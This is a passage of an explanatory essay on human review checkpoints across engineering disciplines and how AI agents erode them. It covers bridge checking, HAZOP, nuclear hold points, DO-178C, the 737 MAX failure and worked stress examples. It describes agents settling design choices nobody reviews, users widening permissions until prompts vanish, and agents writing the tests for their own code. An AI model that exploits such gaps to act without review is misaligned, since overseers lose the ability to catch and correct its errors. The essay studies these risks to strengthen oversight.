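# Human checkpoints in AI-assisted engineering, and how AI agents erode them

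## What is a human checkpoint in engineering, and when does it work?

A human checkpoint in engineering is a point where a person judges a piece of work and can stop or change it before it goes on. Examples include design reviews, independent calculations, code reviews and the signature on a drawing. Checkpoints exist because engineers make mistakes, and mistakes cost far more to repair, or can injure someone, once the part is in service or the program is running.

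In the mid-2020s, engineers began to hand whole tasks to AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps with software tools. Software developers did this first, and researchers have since tried agents on jet engine parts and chemical plants. Human checkpoints in this work may remain effective, become ineffective, or disappear, and the paperwork often looks the same in each case.

Some checkpoints are formal, meaning that a procedure, standard or law requires them. In software, a developer who wants to change a shared program opens a pull request, a proposed change submitted for review, and on many teams nobody may merge it until a colleague has read and approved it. Heavier industries use hold points, where work must stop until a named person or body releases it. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has rules on storing spent fuel that require a project's documents to identify any mandatory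 hold points and bar people from inspecting their own work. An engineer's seal on a set of structural drawings is also a formal checkpoint. Under US law, the engineer is expected to have had responsible charge of the work, roughly direct control and personal supervision, before sealing it.

An informal checkpoint is a judgement that an engineer makes while doing the work, which no procedure lists and nobody records. For example, an engineer copying loads into a spreadsheet might see that the figures are less than a quarter of last year's and stop to ask whether the supplier has switched from newtons to pounds. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) describes this kind of unwritten work at GKN Aerospace, which makes jet engine components. Experienced engineers there had been filling gaps in the written procedures from their own knowledge, and the researchers had to add the missing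 activities to the documents as they developed an agent for stress analysis.

### How an agent differs from earlier software

The AI company Anthropic notes in its research on how people use agents that the term has no agreed definition. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues adopt the short definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A language model reads the task and proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a solver. The surrounding software executes the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model proposes the next action. The loop repeats until the model's output ends the turn, because the task looks complete or something necessary is missing.

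Older engineering software follows steps that a person set beforehand. In the GKN trial, the engine manufacturer had sent new loads for a turbine structure with four changes: a new file format, imperial units instead of metric, new names for the connection points, and a separate instruction to multiply all forces along one axis by 1.04. A conventional script would have needed a new parser for the file, and the new names would have made the structural model fail. Someone would have noticed those failures, but the units and the 1.04 factor would have caused what Pradas-Gómez and colleagues class as silent errors, in which the script runs to the end and delivers wrong loads. The agent picked up all four changes, wrote a new processing script around the company's verified tools, and produced correct loads in ten runs out of ten.

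A chat assistant also differs from an agent in that it answers one request, and a person decides what to do with the answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) stresses that an agent's user faces a stream of intermediate actions, generated faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (Alenezi, 2026) distinguishes agents from compilers and autocomplete on the same basis. Those tools help with a task that a person is carrying out, whereas an agent takes an intent and returns outcomes for review.

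### Approving steps, supervising, and reviewing results

A person can oversee an agent in three broad ways. The first is to approve each step, usually through permission prompts, in which the agent asks for approval of one action before taking it. The second is to supervise the work as it proceeds, following the log and interrupting when something looks wrong. The third is to leave the agent alone and review only the result.

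Writers on AI call a person who approves each step "in the loop" and a person who supervises "on the loop". Terms for other roles vary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" for a person who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, while *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) uses "out of the loop" for a person who gives the agent occasional guidance. Neither label quite fits an engineer who reads one finished calculation closely, so it is safer to describe what the person does.

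The two engineers in the GKN trial checked the agent's work at different points. One, familiar with agents, asked for a plan, approved it, and inspected the script and output files at the end. The other, new to agents, asked for one step at a time and checked a single load case before going on. Both reached the same correct result, but the agent made no serious mistake in either session, so the trial does not show which engineer would have caught one.

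Review at the end seems to be the norm among software developers. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at one large company. The developers rarely watched an agent in real time. They set limits beforehand on what the agent could touch and worked out a plan with it, and they split big jobs into small ones, which may be why they felt little need to watch.

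The choice determines which errors a person can stop. A pull request shows the code that an agent wrote, but it may not show a file that the agent deleted along the way, and by the time of review the file is gone. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) therefore recommends that teams treat code review and the approval of actions as separate checks.

### What a checkpoint needs

Researchers disagree about how much human oversight can achieve. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concluded that the vast majority of research shows people failing to oversee algorithms reliably, and that requiring them to do so creates a false sense of security. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) found the record more mixed, since human operators have sometimes caught the errors of automated systems. It proposed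 four conditions for success. The overseer must have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be able to control their own attention and actions, and want to reduce the risk. For engineering work, it helps to use a more detailed list of conditions: information, competence, time, independence, authority to refuse, and a place before the irreversible step.

Information here means being able to see what the work will do, and permission prompts often don't show this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a Python setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts like this contributed to 31 of the 290 reports in that study.

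The reviewer must also be competent to judge what they see. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) divides competence in safety work into knowledge of the domain, knowledge of the standards, operational experience, understanding of the context, and judgement. A compliance specialist may know the automotive safety standard thoroughly and still miss a new way for a control system to fail. Context can change how serious a hazard is. Siddique rates an unexpected arm movement by a robot as low-severity in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of a person with dementia. Competence also includes familiarity with the particular product, which a team can lose as it accepts work that none of its members wrote. The resulting gap between what a team has accepted and what anyone in it understands is called comprehension debt.

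Agents most obviously strain the condition that reviewers have enough time. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), which presents a platform for designing chemical plants with agents, addresses the problem that agents produce engineering work faster than people can check it. It does not show that the platform saves time once engineers' review is counted. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner admits to approving requests without much thought when rushing to deliver.

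An independent check is one by someone who did not produce the work and does not depend on its author's reasoning. A different name on the form satisfies only half of this. A reviewer who begins from an agent's finished analysis has already taken over its way of dividing up the problem, and Siddique has modelled what that might cost in hazard analysis, the search for ways in which a system could hurt someone. Suppose that an engineer working alone would find 85 percent of the hazards, and an AI system 65 percent. Reading the AI's list first narrows what the engineer thinks of (a factor of 0.8), uses up most of the effort on verification (0.3), and makes the engineer drop some findings that the list lacks (0.7). Management sees a draft appear in minutes and cuts the schedule from 40 hours to 24 (0.6). Multiplied together, these leave about a tenth of the engineer's ability to find what the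 AI missed:

0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6) × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

So the pair finds fewer hazards than the engineer alone. If the engineer works first and the AI then looks for gaps, the model gives 0.90. Siddique picked the values for illustration, and nobody has measured them in safety work. The better result is also partly built in, because the model assumes that an AI working second can only add to what the engineer has found. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it would affect even a conscientious reviewer.

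A checkpoint works only if the reviewer has real authority to refuse. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for cases such as a stop button that does not work, or a workplace that ignores the overseer's interventions by default. A more common case is probably the reviewer who is formally allowed to reject work but is penalised when the schedule slips. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes it a principle that overriding the system should not harm the reviewer's career. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is present but cannot, in practice, exercise independent judgement.

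Finally, the check must come before any step that can't be undone. *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (2026) gives a sensible order for plant design, in which agents propose changes, tools check them, and engineers review and authorize them before they go out. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* examined a public collection of agent workflows and found that 36 percent included human approval, mostly for actions that were destructive, financial, external or in a live system. Teams can also postpone the irreversible step by making an agent's changes easy to roll back, so that a review an hour late may still be in time.

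A reviewer with all of these advantages can still fail to check carefully because of automation bias or habituation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with less checking than it needs. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) recounts how human factors researchers distinguish errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Errors of omission are harder for an engineering reviewer to avoid because the page contains nothing to object to. Habituation is the decline in a reviewer's attention after many similar, mostly harmless requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how users who get used to confirmation prompts begin to approve them without scrutiny, so the prompts no longer provide a check. It also cites evidence that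 experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt agents more often, so a drop in manual approvals does not by itself prove that people have stopped paying attention.

### How much does a checkpoint stop?

A simple piece of accounting puts these conditions together. For any one checkpoint,

**share of serious errors stopped = share that reach the checkpoint × share noticed there × share of those acted on**

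Researchers have to measure the middle factor, the detection rate, by experiment. For instance, they can plant known errors, called seeded defects, in the work and see whether reviewers find them. Information, competence, time and independence mostly affect this factor. Authority mostly affects the last factor, and placement mostly affects the first, since an error only counts as reaching the checkpoint if it gets there before it has done its damage.

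The numbers here and in the table are illustrative. In a review that works fairly well, 95 of every 100 serious errors might reach the reviewer, who notices 60 percent of them, and the team acts on 95 percent of what the reviewer reports. The review then stops about 54 of the 100 errors (0.95 × 0.60 × 0.95 ≈ 0.54). When an agent does the work under the same written procedure, some decisions may never come before the reviewer, so that only 60 errors arrive, and the reviewer, hurried and used to good output, may notice only 30 percent of them. The review then stops about 17 errors (0.60 × 0.30 × 0.95 ≈ 0.17), even though the form carries the same signature. The table adds a third review, in which people look as carefully as in the first but managers usually overrule them.

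| Review | Never reach the reviewer | Reach the reviewer unnoticed | Noticed but overruled | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working (0.95 × 0.60 × 0.95) | 5 | 38 | 3 | 54 |
| Partly skipped and inattentive (0.60 × 0.30 × 0.95) | 40 | 42 | 1 | 17 |
| Overruled (0.95 × 0.60 × 0.30) | 5 | 38 | 40 | 17 |

An organization can therefore lose a checkpoint by skipping it, by going through it without attention, or by overruling it. The last two rows stop the same number of errors but need quite different repairs. Because the factors multiply, repairing only one of them has a limited effect. In the middle row, sending nearly all the work back to the reviewer without restoring attention raises the number of errors stopped from 17 to 27, while restoring attention alone raises it to 34.

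The factors also affect one another, which the formula leaves out. Suppose the team in the middle row adds permission prompts so that everything goes to the reviewer, and the extra prompts lower the detection rate from 30 percent to 15. The product is then 0.95 × 0.15 × 0.95 ≈ 0.14, so the review stops fewer errors than it did before.

The share of errors a checkpoint catches is an incomplete measure, because what matters in the end is how many errors get through, and an agent may make fewer of them. With these numbers, the working review misses 46 of every 100 errors and the eroded one misses 83, so the product would be no worse off if an agent made about 55 serious errors where people had made 100. Whether agents are that good at a given engineering task has to be measured, and small trials provide little evidence. The GKN agent passed ten times in a row, which, by the statistical bound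 that Pradas-Gómez and colleagues use, supports 95 percent confidence only in a success rate above about 74 percent on that one task. Showing a rate above 99 percent with the same confidence would take 299 passes in a row.

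## Which judgement checkpoints do engineering disciplines rely on?

Every engineering discipline has somebody examine the work before it becomes costly or dangerous to change. The disciplines differ in what that person examines, and even more in how independent of the design that person must be. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) notes that IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems and software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Technical independence roughly matches the earlier definition of an independent check. Reviewers have managerial independence if they answer to someone other than the project's manager, and financial independence if the project does not control their budget. Few of the checkpoints below require all three.

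### Bridges and buildings

The UK grades its checks on highway structures unusually clearly. The system goes back to a run of bridge failures around 1970, at Yarra in Australia, Milford Haven in Wales, Koblenz in Germany and over the Danube in Austria, all while the bridges were going up. The British government responded by requiring an independent check of design and computations, and an earlier agreement on how the designer would go about the work. CG 300, the document that sets out the procedure on Standards for Highways, calls this earlier agreement "approval in principle". (The details here are from the February 2025 version, which a later one has superseded.)

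The approval in principle records the design criteria, including the loading and the methods of analysis. For all but minor structures, the designer and the checker sign it, and a technical approval authority agrees to it before detailed design begins. The checker reviews the calculations; the authority does not, even if the designer sends them. Who may act as checker depends on the structure's category.

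Category 0 covers small structures that fully follow the standards, such as single spans under 5 metres. Category 1 includes single spans from 5 metres up to 20, provided the bridge does not cross at too sharp an angle. In both categories, another engineer must check the design independently but may belong to the design team. Category 3 covers complex structures, including any with a span over 50 metres, a suspension system, a novel design or critical parts that are hard to inspect. A separate organization must check these, and the authority must agree to the choice. Category 2 covers everything else and requires a check by a separate team, which may work for the same firm.

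CG 300 also limits what the designer and checker may share. The checker builds separate analytical models, and the two may compare results as they go but may not exchange calculation sheets. This rules out a weaker check, in which a second engineer reads through the first one's calculation.

Both sides still work from the same approval in principle, so a wrong assumption in it could pass through both analyses. The checker must report anything in the approval that needs changing, but may not notice it. In the 1980s, the researchers John Knight and Nancy Leveson found a similar weakness in software. Programmers who had worked separately from the same specification produced versions that tended to fail on the same inputs. *Who Verifies the Builder?* concludes from this that nominal independence does not make failures statistically independent.

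Construction may not proceed until the authority has formally accepted the design certificates. A later certificate covers the finished work, and the public may not use the bridge until the authority accepts it, at least in interim form.

In the United States, the local building department reviews a building's sealed structural drawings before it issues a permit. The engineer who seals the drawings normally directed the design, so the seal is not an independent check. An independent check has to come from the building department, whose reviews vary in depth, or from an outside reviewer where local rules require one for large or unusual buildings.

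### Process plants

A chemical plant can go wrong in ways that no single specialist would foresee, so its main checkpoint is a series of team meetings called a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. The team works through the plant's piping diagrams section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to the intended operation. For "reverse flow" in a pipe feeding a reactor, the team discusses what could push material back up the pipe, what would happen then, and what would prevent it.

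The main US rule is *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, from OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator. It accepts HAZOP as one of several methods of hazard analysis. The team doing the analysis must have expertise in engineering and process operations, and must include at least one employee with experience of the particular process and one member who knows the method of analysis. A qualified team must update the analysis at least every five years. The rule relies on this mix of knowledge and on the employer's duty to resolve the team's recommendations and document how. It does not require the team to be independent of the plant's designers.

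Because plants change after the study is finished, the rule also requires a procedure for management of change. Before altering the chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must address the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last, and who must authorize it. A "replacement in kind", which satisfies the design specification, is exempt. Someone replacing a valve must therefore judge whether the new one meets that specification, and that judgement determines whether anyone else reviews the change.

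The last checkpoint is the pre-startup safety review, which applies to new plants and significant modifications. Before any highly hazardous chemical enters the process, the review must confirm that the equipment matches the design, adequate procedures are in place and operators are trained. In a new plant, the employer must also have resolved the recommendations of the hazard analysis. OSHA lets the employer decide who carries out the review, so a company could comply even if the reviewer reports to the manager who is waiting to start the plant.

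### Nuclear plants

US nuclear plants must follow a federal quality assurance rule, Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50. CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50* gives the text as of August 2026. A company may verify a design through a design review, an alternative or simplified calculation, or a test programme. If it uses a test instead of other checks, it must test a prototype under the most adverse design conditions. Someone other than the original designer must verify the design, but both may work for the same organization.

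That leaves open whether a designer's supervisor counts as someone else. A supervisor who chose the approach has a stake in it, even if they did none of the calculations. In the 1970s, the NRC revised its position on design quality assurance after public comments, and the only significant change concerned verification by supervisors.

The US Department of Energy runs its own nuclear facilities under separate rules, and DOE's *Configuration Management* (2003) lists what a verifier of a design change should confirm. The list starts with whether the designer has correctly identified the inputs and constraints, followed by whether the analyses and calculations are complete and correct. This order is sensible because even a flawless calculation gives a wrong result if the inputs are wrong, and a reviewer who starts with the arithmetic may never get back to checking the inputs.

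Appendix B also deals with authority, which many review procedures neglect. People who perform quality assurance must report high enough in the company to have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". As in the spent fuel rules, work may not go past a hold point without a designated representative's consent. A typical hold point comes just before a concrete pour, since nobody can inspect the reinforcing steel afterwards.

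### Aircraft and cars

Regulators assess airborne software against the DO-178C standard. It assigns software one of five levels based on the worst effect of a failure, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Passenger entertainment is a typical level E system, according to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019). Each level above E has a list of objectives, such as showing that the source code meets its requirements, and the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) advises developers to satisfy every objective for their software's level. Regulators cannot certify the aircraft without evidence that the software meets these objectives, or equivalent evidence that they accept.

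Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, counts the objectives at each level and how many of them require independence:

| Level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives | Of which with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |

Level C has only 13 percent fewer objectives than level A, but the number requiring independence is three quarters lower. Developers of level C software therefore do most of the same checks as level A developers, but far fewer of those checks need a second person.

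DO-178C defines independence fairly narrowly. *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, from another tool vendor, LDRA, explains that the verifier must be someone other than the developer of the item, but need not belong to a different company or even a different reporting structure. The same person may write the code and the tests of the high-level requirements, but someone else should write the tests of the detailed, low-level requirements. LDRA adds that a qualified tool can sometimes replace the second person, though it stands to benefit from that provision.

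Car makers follow ISO 26262, which rates hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. The standard calls for "confirmation measures": reviews of key safety documents, an audit of the process, and an assessment of whether the system as a whole achieves functional safety. At ASIL B, it recommends that someone other than the person who did the work carry out the assessment. At ASIL C, it requires an assessor from outside the team, and at ASIL D, one who is independent of the responsible department in management, resources and release authority. The manufacturer should not release the system for production without adequate evidence of safety, including evidence from these measures.

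One confirmation measure, the review of the hazard analysis, requires the highest degree of independence whatever the rating, because the hazard analysis produces the rating. Without an outside review, a team could excuse itself from most of the later checks by rating its own product as low-risk.

### Chips, mechanical parts and ordinary software

For chips, the main checkpoint is sign-off, which comes shortly before tape-out, when the company sends the final layout to the factory. Engineers run checks on timing, power, function and the factory's manufacturing rules. Software produces most of the results, but people still decide whether the tests covered enough and whether to waive a reported violation. There is usually no law on who must approve the design, so companies set their own lists of approvers. They still take sign-off seriously, because a set of masks for an advanced chip can cost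 tens of millions of dollars and a new version takes months.

Mechanical engineering has no single equivalent of DO-178C. A typical company holds design reviews as a part develops, then a checker and an approver sign the drawing before its release to purchasing and manufacturing. After release, changes go through a formal change order, since somebody may already have bought material or cut tooling. ISO 9001, the general quality standard, requires design reviews and verification but lets the company decide how independent the reviewer must be. The rules are stricter for products that can kill when they fail. For example, boilers and pressure vessels made under the American ASME code need an inspector who does not work for the manufacturer.

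In ordinary commercial software, the usual checkpoint is a colleague's review of a pull request, and some organizations require a further approval before the code goes into use. The reviewer usually works on the same team, knows the author and shares the same deadline, so the review most resembles a category 0 or 1 check on a UK bridge. Some teams must also meet outside requirements, such as the payment card industry's security standard, which requires that someone other than the author carry out any manual review of custom code and that management approve the result before release. Most other teams set their own review policy and can change it quickly.

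### How the checkpoints compare

| Discipline | What people judge | Who must agree | Required independence | What waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK highway structures | Basis of design, then calculations and drawings | Checker and technical approval authority | Another engineer, team or organization, depending on category | Construction, then public use |
| US buildings | Structural drawings | Sealing engineer, then building department | None for the engineer; the department is separate | Building permit |
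| Process plants | Hazards, changes, readiness to start | Hazard analysis team and whoever the employer authorizes | None specified | The change, or the arrival of hazardous chemicals |
| Nuclear plants | Adequacy of the design; work at hold points | Design verifier; designated representative | Different person, same organization allowed | Work past the hold point |
| Aircraft software | Requirements, code and tests | Verifier, then aviation regulator | Different person, for more objectives at higher levels | Certification |
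| Cars | Safety documents, process and result | Confirmation reviewers and assessor | From a different person to a different department, mostly by ASIL | Release for production |
| Chips | Timing, power, function, layout | Approvers the company names | Company decides | Making the masks |
| Mechanical parts | Design and drawings | Checker and approver | Company decides, with exceptions such as pressure vessels | Purchasing and manufacture |
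| Ordinary software | Changes to code | Another developer | Usually a teammate | Merging or release |

Within the graded systems, the checker's independence clearly rises with the consequences of failure. The pattern is looser across disciplines. A colleague in the same company may verify the most critical flight control software, whereas a road bridge with a 51-metre span needs a check by a separate firm. This is partly because an aviation regulator provides oversight beyond the software developer's own checks, and probably also because each discipline has built its rules around its own accidents.

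The strictest checks also tend to come just before a step that is hard or expensive to undo, such as pouring concrete, introducing chemicals or making the masks for a chip. For chips, the expense alone is enough to justify a strict check, even without danger to life. Teams working on ordinary software can often withdraw a bad release within minutes, which is partly why they accept lighter review. This justification is weaker when a release deletes data or exposes it to strangers.

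Some disciplines put another demanding check near the beginning, to examine the premises that the rest of the work depends on. Examples are the approval in principle for a bridge and the independent review of a car's hazard analysis. An error is easy to fix at that stage, but if it is missed, later work builds on it and later reviewers may treat it as settled.

### The judgements that procedures leave out

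The formal checkpoints assume that engineers have already caught a good many errors through informal ones. Across the disciplines, common informal checkpoints include:

- choosing which loads, operating conditions or uses to consider, and which to leave out
- deciding how to simplify the real object into a model, for instance whether a joint is rigid or free to turn
- judging whether a drawing, data sheet or material property is current and applies to this job
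- estimating an answer by hand to test what the computer produces
- doubting a number that looks wrong, and stopping to find out why
- asking a colleague who has worked on something similar
- noticing a problem that lies outside the assigned task
- recognizing that a change is big enough to need a formal review

A hand calculation shows how much one of these can do. Take a beam 12 metres long that carries 20 kilonewtons per metre. If its ends are free to rotate, the largest bending moment, at the middle, is

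wL²/8 = 20 × 12² / 8 = 360 kN·m

Suppose the computer model gives 120 at that point. The engineer who has done the estimate will see that the result is too low by a factor of exactly three, and may recognize wL²/24, the value at the middle of a beam whose ends cannot rotate. The software's arithmetic is correct, but someone entered the ends as fixed. If the real connections let them rotate, the middle of the beam will have to resist three times the moment in the model. The estimate takes a minute, and the project file does not record it.

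Some disciplines have made part of this formal. Nuclear engineers may use a simplified calculation as their official design verification, and bridge designers must record their loading and methods in the approval in principle. These are exceptions, and even these documents record the assumptions someone chose, with little about the ones they rejected.

The last judgement on the list matters because it determines whether a change reaches the formal checks. The person replacing a valve decides whether it is a replacement in kind. A bridge designer proposes the category, although the authority has to agree. A programmer may decide that an edit is too trivial to mention to the security team. If that judgement is wrong, the problem may never reach the formal checkpoint, even when the checkpoint works exactly as written.

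Informal checks are easy to undervalue because they aren't recorded, so there are no good figures for how many errors they stop. When an engineer fixes a mistake before a review, the work appears to the reviewers to have had few errors in the first place.

### When the formal checks failed: the Boeing 737 MAX

These checkpoints failed before AI agents arrived, sometimes badly. The Boeing 737 MAX passed one of the most elaborate approval processes in engineering, yet two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high.

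Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and counter it quickly. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but had not simulated the sensor fault that might trigger MCAS. The test pilots therefore did not face the other cockpit warnings that such a fault would set off, which the crews of the two aircraft that crashed had to deal with. Indonesian investigators noted that, because of the rating, MCAS also did not undergo a more rigorous failure analysis.

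The Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to provide the independent check, but it had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf. During development, Boeing also changed MCAS to move the tail surface about four times as far as in the original design, and key FAA staff did not learn of this. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and had limited involvement in approving it, so the agency could not independently assess whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. The panel thought FAA specialists would probably have examined MCAS more closely if they had known more about it.

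The FAA reviewers' formal independence had little effect here because the information did not reach them. In the earlier accounting, much of the loss occurred before the error reached these reviewers. Pressure and silence inside Boeing caused some of it. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had called the outcome catastrophic. Boeing employees with delegated FAA authority knew of the result, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

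A law Congress passed at the end of 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about such systems to the FAA. It also requires the agency to review assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating approval of a critical design feature.

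## How can an agent remove a checkpoint without anyone deciding to remove it?

The approval of the 737 MAX became a much weaker check through choices that investigators could later trace, such as what to test in the simulator and what to delegate. AI agents can weaken a review while the written procedure stays the same, through smaller changes that nobody thinks of as decisions about review. For example, a developer clicks "don't ask again" to save a few seconds, or an engineer hands an agent a whole analysis instead of doing it in stages.

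This can happen in at least six ways. Five of them keep some of the work from reaching a person in time, so in the earlier accounting they lower the share of errors that reach the checkpoint. In the sixth, the agent writes the tests for its own code, and the work still reaches a reviewer but comes with weaker evidence.

### Several steps become one

An engineer who does a long task by hand pauses between steps. For example, they finish the geometry of a part, look at it, and then apply the loads. Nobody planned these pauses as checks, but the engineer does a lot of informal checking during them. An agent runs the same steps without stopping, and the engineer sees the result at the end.

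A request always leaves out some details. The agent needs a value or a rule for each missing detail before it can continue, so it takes one from the files it can read or uses the usual one. Later steps build on that choice. The final output may mention it, but a reader who didn't know there was a choice is unlikely to look for it.

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary programmer who is building a website to manage papers for a scientific conference. The programmer asks an agent to restrict who can see what, and the agent produces a long plan with a line about hiding reviewers' names from authors. This amounts to single-blind review, in which reviewers can still see who wrote each paper. The programmer might well have preferred to hide the authors' names too, but the line seems sensible and accepting the plan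 is easiest, so the programmer never considers the choice.

The same researchers had 14 programmers add features to existing software, using either an ordinary planning agent or a tool the researchers had built, which asks about each design decision separately. With the tool, the programmers' understanding matched the finished code more closely. The study was small and the researchers were testing their own tool, so it is only modest evidence that people lose track of decisions presented inside a long plan.

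Some of these choices affect people outside the project. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *(No) Separation of Concerns* that an agent adding a feature also settles how long the feature keeps users' data, whether personal data goes into the logs, and whether a new screen works with a screen reader. A developer may then approve the pull request without anyone having deliberately made any of those choices.

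The average harm from this is unclear. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites Konrad and colleagues, who argue that agents now make architectural decisions that nobody reviews. It also cites Larsen and Moghaddam, who found no change in the number of architectural "smells", or signs of poor structure, after Java projects adopted agents. So the unreviewed decisions may be no worse than the ones people used to make. But an average like this is weak evidence about the occasional choice that conflicts with something only the team knows.

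Engineering simulation is moving the same way. According to *VFEAgent* (2026), early tools automated single stages, such as dividing a part into a mesh, and a person had to carry the work from one stage to the next. Newer agents run the whole sequence from geometry to analysis. *MarkovSim* (2026) notes that even a simple stress analysis takes dozens of operations in the simulation software, so engineers have an obvious reason to automate them.

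Wilke (2026) argues in *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* that the bottleneck in this field is usually the human work around the solver rather than the solver itself. This work includes choosing the supports, identifying the relevant design code and interpreting the results. These steps may take the most time, but they are also where an analyst exercises judgement, so a tool that removes the delay may also remove an informal checkpoint.

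### Seven decisions about a bracket

Suppose an engineer must show that a steel bracket sticking out 200 mm from a wall is strong enough to carry a pump. The usual method is finite element analysis, which divides the bracket into many small elements and calculates the stress in each. The result depends on at least seven decisions.

The engineer has to decide which load cases (combinations of force that the bracket must survive) to use, how to represent the bracket's supports, what stress the material can take, and how to size and arrange the elements of the mesh. A mesh that is too coarse gives a wrong answer, so the engineer also has to judge convergence, or whether the result has stopped changing as the elements get smaller. Some very high stresses come from the model rather than the real part. At a perfectly sharp inside corner, for example, the calculated stress keeps rising as the mesh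 gets finer. Someone must decide which peaks to disregard and how much margin is enough.

The table compares two ways of working. In the first, an engineer does the analysis and a colleague checks the report. In the second, an engineer writes a few sentences asking an agent for a complete analysis, then reads the report. The entries describe typical practice, which varies between companies, and are not based on measurements.

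| Decision | Engineer does the work: who makes it | Who sees it | Agent does the work: who makes it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load cases | Engineer, often after asking the designer or operator | Engineer and checker | Agent, from the request and files | Report's reader sees the cases included |
| Supports | Engineer | Engineer; checker if the report has a diagram | Agent | Reader, if the report describes them |
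| Material limits | Engineer, from a data sheet | Engineer and checker | Agent, from a file or a typical value | Reader sees the number, perhaps not its origin |
| Mesh | Engineer | Usually only the engineer | Agent | Often nobody |
| Convergence | Engineer | Engineer; checker if the report includes the comparison | Agent | Reader, if the report includes it |
| Stress peaks to disregard | Engineer, sometimes with a senior colleague | Engineer, colleague and usually checker | Agent | Perhaps nobody, or whoever reads the log |
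| Acceptable margin | Design standard or lead engineer | Everyone who reads the report | Agent, unless the request specifies it | Reader sees "pass", and usually the figure |

The checker in the first case does not see everything either, and in many offices never opens the model. The main difference is that in the first case one person had to make all seven decisions, and so thought about each of them. In the second case, nobody may have thought about all seven. An engineer can specify any of them in the request, but has to think of it first.

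A single missing load case can reverse the conclusion. Say the arm of the bracket is 60 mm wide and 15 mm thick, and the pump exerts a force of 1.5 kN at the end. Then the largest bending stress, next to the wall, is roughly

(1,500 × 200) / (60 × 15² / 6) ≈ 133 MPa

If the steel yields at 250 MPa, the safety factor is about 1.9, above the required 1.5. But if maintenance workers stand on the bracket to reach a valve, they add another 1 kN. The stress rises to 222 MPa and the safety factor drops to 1.1, so the bracket fails the requirement. A reviewer would find no wrong figure in the first report, but an engineer who had visited the plant or phoned someone there might have known about the extra load.

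Wilke has tried nearly the same case with real agents. In 22 minutes, and for about a dollar, they turned a photograph of an L-shaped steel bracket into a report on its compliance with a design code. The agents estimated the bracket's dimensions and material from the photograph. They tried three assumptions about the supports and four variations in load, material and mesh, concluded that the bracket would fail, and proposed a redesign.

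Automated gates between the stages could reject the work, pass it, or pass it with a warning. A marginal convergence result or a known stress peak caused by the model could pass with a warning. The run then continued, and the supervising engineer had to resolve the warning at sign-off. The engineer therefore reviewed the decision about which peaks to disregard only after the agents had based a conclusion and a redesign on it.

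Wilke insists that a professional engineer must review and sign off any such analysis. The agents make this review easier in one respect, because they record their assumptions and warnings as they go, which few human analysts do as thoroughly. But reading the whole record would probably take much longer than 22 minutes. The engineer would also have to measure the bracket, because a single photograph cannot show its true size.

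*Human-Enhanced Loop Modeling (HELM)* (2026) keeps some human checkpoints. It divides the modelling of concrete bridge barriers among three agents, which handle the geometry and mesh, the supports, and the material. A human modeller then inspects the generated result in the finite element software. This inspection should catch a misplaced support but may miss a wrong material strength, which looks the same on the screen as a correct one.

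### Permissions widen one click at a time

A coding agent that asks permission before each action gives its user many chances to stop it, but also many chances to turn off future prompts. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can click "don't ask again" or write an allow-rule, a setting that lets matching commands run without a prompt.

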